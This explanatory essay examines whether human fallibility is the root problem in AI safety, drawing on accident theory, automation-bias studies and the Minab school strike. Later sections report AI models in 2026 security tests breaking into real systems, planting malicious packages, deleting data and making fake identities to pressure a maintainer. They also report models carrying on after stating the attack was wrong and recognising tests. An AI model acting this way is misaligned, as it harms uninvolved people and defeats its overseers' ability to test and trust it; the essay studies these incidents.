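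One commenter doubted the comparison, noting that pilots confused the levers partly because they were so close together, and that it isn't clear how close an AI system's dangerous uses will be to its useful ones. Wentworth then suggested imagining a panel with many switches and dials. Somebody writes down a combination that extends the flaps, without noticing that it also retracts the landing gear if an unrelated switch is in the wrong position. Nobody can test every combination, so the mistake goes unnoticed until the instructions fail.

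He also compares safety to rolling dice. A designer who deals with a problem in advance rolls once, but if the designer leaves it to the users, they roll every time they use the system, and eventually somebody rolls badly. Shah replies that people might roll less and less often. He suspects that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and he thinks AI could help keep them falling.

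The arithmetic supports Shah if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1 per cent a year, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one within a century. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is less than 10 per cent. But people reduce accident rates largely by studying accidents, which works poorly when the first accident puts bomb plans on the internet. Shah agrees that AI systems will eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thinks people can be responsible for some of it until then, so the two disagree mainly about timing.

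Another commenter saw the story as a case of dangerous technology spreading too widely, and wanted developers to keep model weights closed and control what people can do with released models. Wentworth agrees that restricting access is necessary but doesn't think it is enough, because a small group of trusted users could ask for a generator and make the same mistake. Limiting the AI's capabilities would prevent the mistake, but people would not get the generator. Abram Demski, a researcher who also commented, would have the system keep talking to the user until it was confident that the user understood and approved of the consequences. This is probably the most attractive solution, but it needs a model that can foresee those consequences, and a model limited enough to prevent the accident might not be able to.

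### Accident theory

The human-failure framing draws heavily on the work of accident researchers, who have long argued about how much to blame the last person who touched the controls.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain disasters like the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called a system *complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or see, and *tightly coupled* if one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. The flash crash of 2010 is a good example. Extra safety devices may not help much, because they make the system more complex.

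Perrow's views only partly support fixing institutions and leaving the technology alone. He thought aviation was worth improving, but he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he believed their unavoidable risks outweighed any reasonable benefit.

In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the psychologist James Reason studied how errors come to cause harm. An organisation usually has several layers of defence, and each has gaps, like a slice of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the gaps line up. A nurse or pilot may make the final error, but managers and designers may have created the other gaps years earlier by cutting staff or approving a confusing form.

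Several layers of safeguards give much better protection than one only if they fail independently. Four independent checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in 10,000. But if all four rely on the same out-of-date database, an error in it may get past all of them. Adding a layer can also make people neglect the others. *The AI Safety Paradox*, from a research group, the Collective Intelligence Project, warns that developers who see a chatbot refuse to write malicious code may skip security controls of their own. It gives no figures, but the worry is reasonable.

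In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can happen without any part failing. She thinks even a good model of safety as layers of defense misses this. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, its sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software took this for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software each did what their specifications required. Leveson sees safety as a property of the whole system, including managers and regulators as well as machines. It would follow that nobody can say whether an AI model is safe without knowing where people will use it. A model that is safe in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every dose might be dangerous in one where nobody does.

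Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, applies this way of thinking to blame. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, he treats "human error" as the starting point of an investigation. People usually do what seems sensible given their aims, knowledge and time, so an investigator should find out why the fatal choice seemed sensible. Otherwise the organisation replaces the person who made it and puts the next one in the same position. Explaining a decision this way doesn't excuse it, but it does make it harder to say when somebody deserves punishment.

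### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments less well than people with no aid. Some followed the aid even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

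In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice in all six cases, and the other received deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

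The trial suggests that even trained doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of them would have got the three sabotaged cases right on their own. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025) by having 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but the researchers also measured a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned an assessment that had been correct. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the effects more severe.

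Given those results, a hospital could reasonably adopt the system because its average improved, but some patients would still get a worse diagnosis than they would have without it. The hospital can't easily fix this by having the AI explain itself. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people from relying on wrong recommendations.

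### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 deaths. The school had just announced it was closing because of the war, and many parents were still on their way to collect their children.

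The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, had worked out the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

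That data had been wrong for years before the war. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, for which Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

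Commanders had other reasons to doubt the record. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the Pentagon's own software for developing targets repeatedly warned that the old intelligence needed to be verified again.

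In recent years the Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for preventing civilian deaths by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

The AI system involved was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, generates targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage afterwards. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. According to Torpey, Maven received the site, listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day.

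Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the system. Some expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. If this account is right, they made an error of omission, because they took the lack of an alarm as a sign that the record was sound.

Maven was one step in a longer process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how intelligence staff first build a database of possible targets and a list of places the military must not strike, such as schools. Later, a specialist chooses the weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the database into orders. A lawyer who reads that a building is a military base will advise on striking a military base, so the later checks could do little about an error made at the start unless somebody went back and looked at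 the site itself.

### What is still in dispute about Minab

Soon after the strike, many people blamed AI. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that anonymous officials initially thought AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. In March, Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and others told him that the base would have been on a list of fixed targets built up over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

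Bloomberg's report in September doesn't really contradict this. People made the original error, but an AI platform could still have passed it on and helped set a pace at which nobody corrected it. The early articles were too quick to treat "human" and "AI" as the only two possible explanations.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. According to Torpey, two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The company can still consistently say that its product met the specification, because the specification didn't include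 the check that might have saved the children. This is the kind of accident Leveson describes.

The role of Anthropic's model Claude is even less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One instead describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and doesn't recommend targets directly. Albergotti says that language models like Claude scan and summarise documents for the platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. If he doesn't know, Anthropic would find it hard to learn anything from the case.

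David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026). He is probably right, since Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, but that doesn't show how carefully anyone looked. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

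Whether the strike was an accident in the ordinary sense is also disputed. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. None of the reports contains evidence that anyone meant to hit a school. But recklessness is worse than an honest mistake, and it is hard to blame only the system when a commander ignores a warning for the sake of speed. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran in March, and later said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

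Nobody has shown what would have happened without Maven. The base was a fixed target on an old list, so a slower campaign might have struck it too. Similar disasters happened long before this technology, as in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Still, the number of strikes matters even if AI makes no single decision worse. If one record in 500 were dangerously out of date, the military would hit a wrong target about once every five days at 100 strikes a day, and about twice a day at 1,000.

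Albergotti suggests that AI could make fewer such mistakes than people. This is plausible if the system is designed to look for them, but there is little sign of it so far. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features to prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

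### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

Lewis thinks that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. Kasneci and Kasneci argue more broadly that the most serious failure of AI may be that it gradually weakens the ways people and institutions notice, challenge and correct errors.

Kasneci and Kasneci describe this failure as a slow process. A system that is usually right earns trust, and people check it less. Severe failures are too rare to restore their caution, so they come to rely on the system more than they have good reason to. Kasneci and Kasneci call this growing gap *calibration debt*. The organisation may still have a person approve every decision, but that person may lack the time, evidence, expertise or authority to disagree, a situation the paper terms *fictional human oversight*. Other people then reuse the AI's polished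 output without seeing how uncertain it was. By the time a serious error occurs, the organisation has become worse at catching it.

This perspective piece presents no new data and does not estimate how common these failures are. Some evidence for the mechanism comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres began using AI to help spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop, but it is what one would expect if the doctors were losing practice.

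People did much of the damage to error correction in the Minab case. The analyst's note was lost in 2019 because two systems didn't connect, and officials chose to cut the civilian-harm teams. AI probably made those weaknesses matter more, because a faster process needs better checks and these had been weakened.

The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the site of the school. By early July, according to Cohen, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its standard review, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. Centcom had also restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it. One US official said a separate independent investigation was meant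 to replace the third stage, and that both could not happen at once. Cohen's sources disagreed. One said Pentagon leaders were in "damage control" because a similar review the year before had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The director of the agency that produced that earlier review later lost his job. The investigation's findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

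Better software can't do much about leaders who don't want to hear the answer, but it may help with the earlier stages. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that an organisation could set a minimum time for reviewing each serious decision, make reviewers justify it in their own words, and show them the original evidence with its date. It could also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, since approval of nearly everything may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is really reviewing it. Planting a few false targets in Centcom's list before the war would have been an easy way to test whether anybody was checking.

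These measures take time, and organisations buy systems like Maven to save time. An organisation under pressure will be tempted to drop the measures first, unless someone outside it insists on keeping them.

### What aviation achieved, and how long it took

Commercial aviation is the best example of people making a dangerous technology safe without making its users infallible. The lever story probably goes back to the Second World War, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied landing accidents in American bombers and recommended controls that pilots could tell apart by touch. After several crashes in the 1970s in which junior crew members noticed a problem but the captain didn't act, airlines began training crews to speak up and captains to listen. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation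 can usually avoid a penalty, which is nearly the opposite of how Centcom handled the Minab interviews.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that about one in 16 million commercial flights has a fatal accident. This is good evidence for Shah's claim that people can keep making accidents rarer. But Barak points out that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100, even though everyone involved had a strong interest in safety. At a steady rate, the risk would have halved about every seven and a half years.

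Barak gives two reasons why AI is harder than aviation. One is speed. He thinks AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships within a decade. By Amodei's account, AI took four years to become a competent programmer. At aviation's average pace of improvement, the accident rate would have fallen by less than a third in that time. Aircraft also changed fairly slowly, so a lesson from one crash usually still applied to the next generation.

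The other reason is that AI has no single outcome to measure. An aircraft either lands safely or it doesn't, but a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in any task that takes intelligence. This makes it hard to give a whole model one safety figure. Measuring safety in a particular use is easier, because a hospital can count missed tumours and a military can count strikes on the wrong building. But someone has to count these errors and publish the results, and a military command in wartime can avoid doing so much more easily than the aviation industry, whose crashes are front-page news.

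## Whether human fallibility is the root problem

Pilots' mistakes caused the landing-gear accidents, but the remedy was to change the controls by putting a rubber wheel on a lever. So even if human fallibility is the root problem in AI safety, it isn't obvious what to do about it. One online commenter compares worrying about AI to mopping up puddles in a house with a hole in the roof, where the hole is human immaturity. This comparison assumes that someone can fix human immaturity.

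### Three claims that sound alike

"Human fallibility is the root problem" could mean any of these:

1. People are a cause of every AI harm.
2. People are the cause that explains most AI harm.
3. People are where intervention does most good.

It is hard to deny that people are a cause of every AI harm. They build the systems, choose the training data and decide what to connect to the internet, and if they had done none of this, there would have been no harm. But AI capability is also a cause of every AI harm by the same reasoning, since a system that could do nothing could not have hurt anyone. Being a cause in this sense can't settle much about safety policy, because the electricity supply is one too.

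Whether human fallibility explains most of the harm depends on what needs explaining. Suppose criminals with AI agents break into one clinic but fail to break into another. If the first clinic had reused a password and the second had not, the reused password explains the difference. Now suppose break-ins at clinics double within a year, while staff choose passwords as badly as before. Their carelessness contributed to every break-in, but it can't by itself explain the rise, because it didn't change.

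It may not make sense to ask how much of the harm comes from human fallibility and how much from AI capabilities. If a break-in needs both a reused password and an agent able to exploit it, removing either would prevent the whole loss. By that measure, each accounts for 100 per cent of the loss, so the shares add up to 200 per cent.

Choosing where to intervene is a different question, which depends on what a measure costs, how much harm it prevents and how easily people can get around it. The rubber wheel was cheap, and it worked for tired pilots as well as alert ones. A measure can be useful without addressing the original cause. If a criminal locks a clinic's files, backup copies can prevent most of the damage, whatever the criminal's reason for choosing that clinic.

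People are always involved in AI risk, but this alone does little to show that the solution is to address human failings. Two writers, Wei Dai and Shubhendra Pal Singhal, have tried to explain the human part in more depth.

### People as unsafe systems

In the 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. One is *distributional shift*, where a system trained in one setting may behave badly in another, as when a cleaning robot trained in a factory is used in an office. The other is the *adversarial example*, an input that makes a system go badly wrong and is usually designed to do so. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults, which even AI systems trying to help people could trigger.

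Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a page of notes, defines a human safety problem as the human counterpart of an AI safety problem. It compares a person addicted to a drug to an AI system that exploits a flaw in its reward, and an employee who serves his own interests at his employer's expense to a misaligned AI system. The page calls these comparisons speculative. It also quotes a description of the human being as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed its safety tests only in a very narrow range of conditions.

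Dai gives an example of what might lie outside that range. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no settled feelings about whether the player may switch it off, whether it helps to save the game first, even if the player never means to restart it, or whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Always leaving the game running isn't safe either, because it could use enormous resources that might have done more good elsewhere.

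Values could also go wrong more gradually, without anyone intending harm. An assistant sincerely trying to please its user might keep trying suggestions and repeat whatever got the warmest response. Over time, it could find what the user is least able to resist, which may be quite different from what they would have chosen on reflection. A society could make the same mistake. If everyone took a pleasant drug with no side effects, probably nobody would check whether this was what they had wanted.

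Dai had described reflection as one of people's built-in safety mechanisms, but a reader objected that it is the dangerous part. A grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while a person's gut feeling is that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience, so people can't trust them far outside it, as the game shows. He later suggested that instinct and reflection should act as checks on each other. This seems right, because they tend to fail in different situations. Instinct helps people resist a clever argument for cruelty but gives them little guidance on saved copies of digital creatures. The check would be weaker against an adviser that could appeal to both.

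Another reader hoped to train the people who supervise AI systems until they no longer had such problems. This might work for supervisors, but users are fallible too, and nobody can replace them with trained experts if the system is meant to help those users get what they want.

Dai argues that human values could fail in this way but doesn't measure how often they do. People have adapted to large changes before, such as the move from farms to cities, though usually over generations. If Dai is right that AI could change people's circumstances much faster, the analogy with distributional shift is worth taking seriously.

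Dai's argument would still be an odd reason to work on people instead of AI, because most of Dai's remedies involve the design of AI systems. A system might learn what people value by modelling them in safe, familiar surroundings where nobody is manipulating them, or it might help real people to reflect. Dai even mentions transferring power from people, who are probably unsafe, to AI systems designed to be safe from the start. That would be a drastic step, and fallible people would have to decide when the systems were ready, but it shows that someone can see human beings as the root of the problem and still want to change the AI.

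### Guns, speed bumps and borrowed judgment

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026), of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues instead that an AI model's judgment comes from people, so a failure of that judgment is partly theirs. Singhal does not argue that people have unreliable values.

The argument draws on a discussion of guns by the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, and their opponents reply that people kill people. Latour rejected both slogans. He thought that picking up a gun changes both the person and the gun, so the two together cause a shooting. For example, an angry man who would otherwise have shouted may shoot if he has a gun. Singhal thinks that AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, and the laws that build on them, lean towards "guns kill people" because their definitions of risk place the failure in the model.

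Latour used the word *delegation* for handing a task to a thing. For example, an engineer who wants drivers to slow down on a campus road can build a speed bump, which keeps slowing them when the engineer isn't there. Singhal argues that training delegates human judgment to a model in much the same way. The judgment comes from the people who wrote the training data, those who ranked the model's answers, and those who drafted its written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Other people set the danger thresholds that determine which safeguards apply to the model.

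On this view, a model that "goes rogue" has crossed a line that people drew, in a situation they didn't foresee. The same behaviour could be rogue under one policy and acceptable under another. Singhal objects to the word because it leaves out the people who drew the line and those who gave the model its goal and tools. The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Singhal thinks AI models now take the blame instead of people.

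The *conscience fallacy* is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Singhal points out that a model often can't tell why a user wants something, and adds that it can't see what other software will do with its answer. Every copy of a model also has the same trained parameters, so an ambiguous clause in its principles can cause the same mistake in all of them at once, whereas in an office a colleague might notice it. Singhal would describe most of the companies' safeguards as security, because they enforce limits the developer chose. Locking a gun in a safe makes it secure, but a safe society is one in which people don't shoot each other, which depends mostly on laws, training and customs.

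Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already assess risks in deployment and assign responsibility inside companies. He replies that the developer still decides which risks matter and whether its own safeguards are good enough. That is a fair criticism of the companies. But Singhal also says that the argument concerns definitions and leaves open how effective the safeguards are. Somebody deciding whether to spend money on the model or on the people around it needs to know how effective they are.

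Delegation also explains less than it seems to. Singhal grants that training transforms the judgments it receives and sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated. In one of the paper's examples, researchers trained GPT-4o further on a narrow set of insecure code, and the model's output then included malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. Singhal reasonably cites this as grounds for regulating data, but nobody had expressed a view about slavery by writing insecure code. Although people produced the model, none of their judgments accounts for this output.

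The argument is more convincing about who should be held responsible for the harm. A dog's owner may have to pay for the injury when it bites a child, even if the owner did nothing to prompt the bite. Similarly, a developer can be responsible for a model's conduct without having delegated that conduct to it. Singhal accepts that a model can be a causal actor, even an autonomous one, and denies only that it is the *sole* author of what it does. Most people who favour limits on AI could accept that.

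### Anthropic's test incidents

These ideas can be checked against two sets of incidents from 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet.

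The models responded differently. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model spent a long time investigating whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. It broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

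Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and concluded that the models had shown *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 had seen clear signs that its surroundings were real, and separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise those signs when shown them without the rest of the task. More evidence made Mythos 5 more willing to admit that it might be doing harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

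The human error mattered a great deal. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Anthropic admits it had never tested a model on an exercise with such mixed signals and no permitted solution. All this fits Singhal's description of a gap in human foresight.

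Yet the same human error doesn't explain why the models behaved differently. When Opus 4.7 received hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have helped a lot with Opus 4.7, and less with Mythos 5. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other incident as severe. The incident seems to have required an unusual combination of a badly set-up test and a model disposed to misread it.

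Anthropic's first account stressed operations, and only a longer investigation revealed the model's part. This also runs against Singhal's prediction that people will blame the model and overlook those behind it. A company that sells a model may find it easier to admit a configuration error than a flaw in its product. Anthropic later accepted both. TechSpot quotes it as admitting a "failure of operational security" and saying that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

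Anthropic holds that a model should behave properly even when other protections fail. This is a reasonable standard for a system that people will use in settings its makers can't check. Hospitals expect the same of surgeons, who should notice they have the wrong patient even if someone else mixed up the forms.

### The UK institute's replay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* says it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and that in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure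 one of the project's maintainers into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

People contributed to this incident in several ways. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which was then its normal practice. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that a misconfiguration put the intended solution off limits. By Anthropic's account, this made the challenge very difficult or perhaps impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI found that in some runs an agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

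AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. This resembles the human safety problems Dai describes, because people applied a judgment that had worked in familiar conditions to new ones. But neither incident tests Dai's main worry, which is that people's *values* will fail. Nothing suggests that AISI's staff had the wrong values.

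*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes AISI's replay of the incident in a simulation. AISI gave Mythos 5 more and more clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked directly, the model increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but its attack rate stayed the same. Even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs.

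An explicit order not to attack had much more effect, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the order was added to the 16 clarifications. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The order appeared in a summary of the model's earlier work. AISI notes that such a rule would more often appear in the main instructions, where it might have worked better.

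These results count against a simple version of either framing. People did fail to give an order, and in the replay an order prevented most of the attacks. But correcting the misunderstanding that was supposed to explain the model's conduct changed only what the model said when asked. Singhal writes that calling a model rogue means reporting "a gap in human judgment" as the act of a machine, but in the replay the model was able to state the right judgment and then acted against it.

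<br>

AISI also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and outsiders whom the model was supposed to leave alone. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The scenario designers made the same choices for all eight models, so the models themselves must explain much of the difference.

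However, the percentages don't show which models are better aligned. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real setting. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, which suggests it might attack if attacking were easier. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test.

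A defender of the root-problem view could answer that people trained all these models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. They call their evidence indirect, but if they are right, developers rewarded the wrong thing. Singhal could fairly treat this as an earlier failure of human judgment. But if every fault in a model counts as a fault in its makers, no finding could count against the view, and it would mean only that people are always involved.

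People were also the last defence. Besides the maintainer who refused the code, a member of the public became suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being vigilant. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which would make the outcome depend less on both the models' behaviour and people's vigilance.

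### Better people or better systems

In real incidents, human flaws and flaws in the AI system tend to appear together. Imagining each without the other helps show what each contributes.

Even people who are honest and careful, have plenty of time, and face no pressure from their organisation could release a misaligned system. They know only what their tests can tell them, and a misaligned system that recognised the tests could pass them all. They would then release it in good faith. If "perfect" people are defined as knowing everything, they would never run a misaligned system, but only because the definition rules it out.

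AISI already faces a mild version of this problem. It can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newer models comes from better alignment and how much comes from better recognition of tests. More conscientious staff would have the same difficulty. Someone could call this ignorance a human failing, but by that definition nobody could ever be free of human failings.

If the system is aligned but people are fallible, the outcome depends largely on whom the system is aligned *with*. A system that does whatever its user intends will help an extortionist. One that follows its developer's intentions may refuse the extortionist but carry out the developer's mistakes. Even well-meaning users can ask for something dangerous without knowing it, as in the fusion generator example.

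Even people who know the danger may be unable to avoid it. Dai imagines a world without nuclear weapons in which someone creates an aligned AI system that is excellent at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had such weapons. But if several governments have the system, each may ask for a bomb because it fears that the others will. Every system does what its user wants, and the world becomes more dangerous. None of the governments need be malicious or stupid, so their situation is as much to blame as they are.

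Neither better people nor aligned systems would therefore be enough to prevent all AI harm, but fixing either can sometimes prevent a particular harm. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests required both an open internet connection and a model willing to use it against outsiders. Isolating the tests would have prevented them, and so would a model that heeded the evidence. Isolation was probably easier, but it protects only the tests. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so the model's behaviour matters more for them.

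### What a fix is worth

A simple calculation shows why the choice of remedy doesn't follow from the root cause. Suppose that criminals using AI make 1,000 attacks a year on a country's hospitals. Two per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The figures are invented, and the yearly loss is

attacks × success rate × cost per success = 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million

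A hospital might halve the success rate by installing better sign-in checks, and an AI company might do the same by blocking suspicious accounts. Better backups might instead halve the damage without changing the success rate. The table compares the results.

| What changes | Success rate | Cost per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $5 million | $100 million |
| Success rate halves | 1% | $5 million | $50 million |
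| Damage halves | 2% | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| Attackers switch to other models | 1.8% | $5 million | $90 million |
| Success rate and damage both halve | 1% | $2.5 million | $25 million |

Halving the success rate saves as much as halving the damage. Human criminals cause every attack in the table, but knowing that doesn't help a hospital choose between sign-in checks and backups. The hospital needs to know what each costs and how well it works.

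The row in which attackers switch models shows how switching can reduce the value of safeguards. Suppose an AI company's safeguards would halve the success rate of anyone who kept using its model, but four in five attackers move to another model that works just as well. Only the remaining fifth are less successful, so the overall success rate falls only to 1.8 per cent. The safeguards save $10 million, instead of the $50 million they would have saved without switching. If they cost $20 million a year, they now cost more than they save, at least as protection against these attacks.

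Backups help whichever model an attacker uses, but an increase in attacks could cancel out their benefit. If cheaper AI doubled the number of attacks to 2,000, halving the damage from each would only bring the yearly loss back to $100 million. The calculation also relies on averages, which are a poor guide when one very rare event, such as an engineered epidemic, could be far worse than all the others together.

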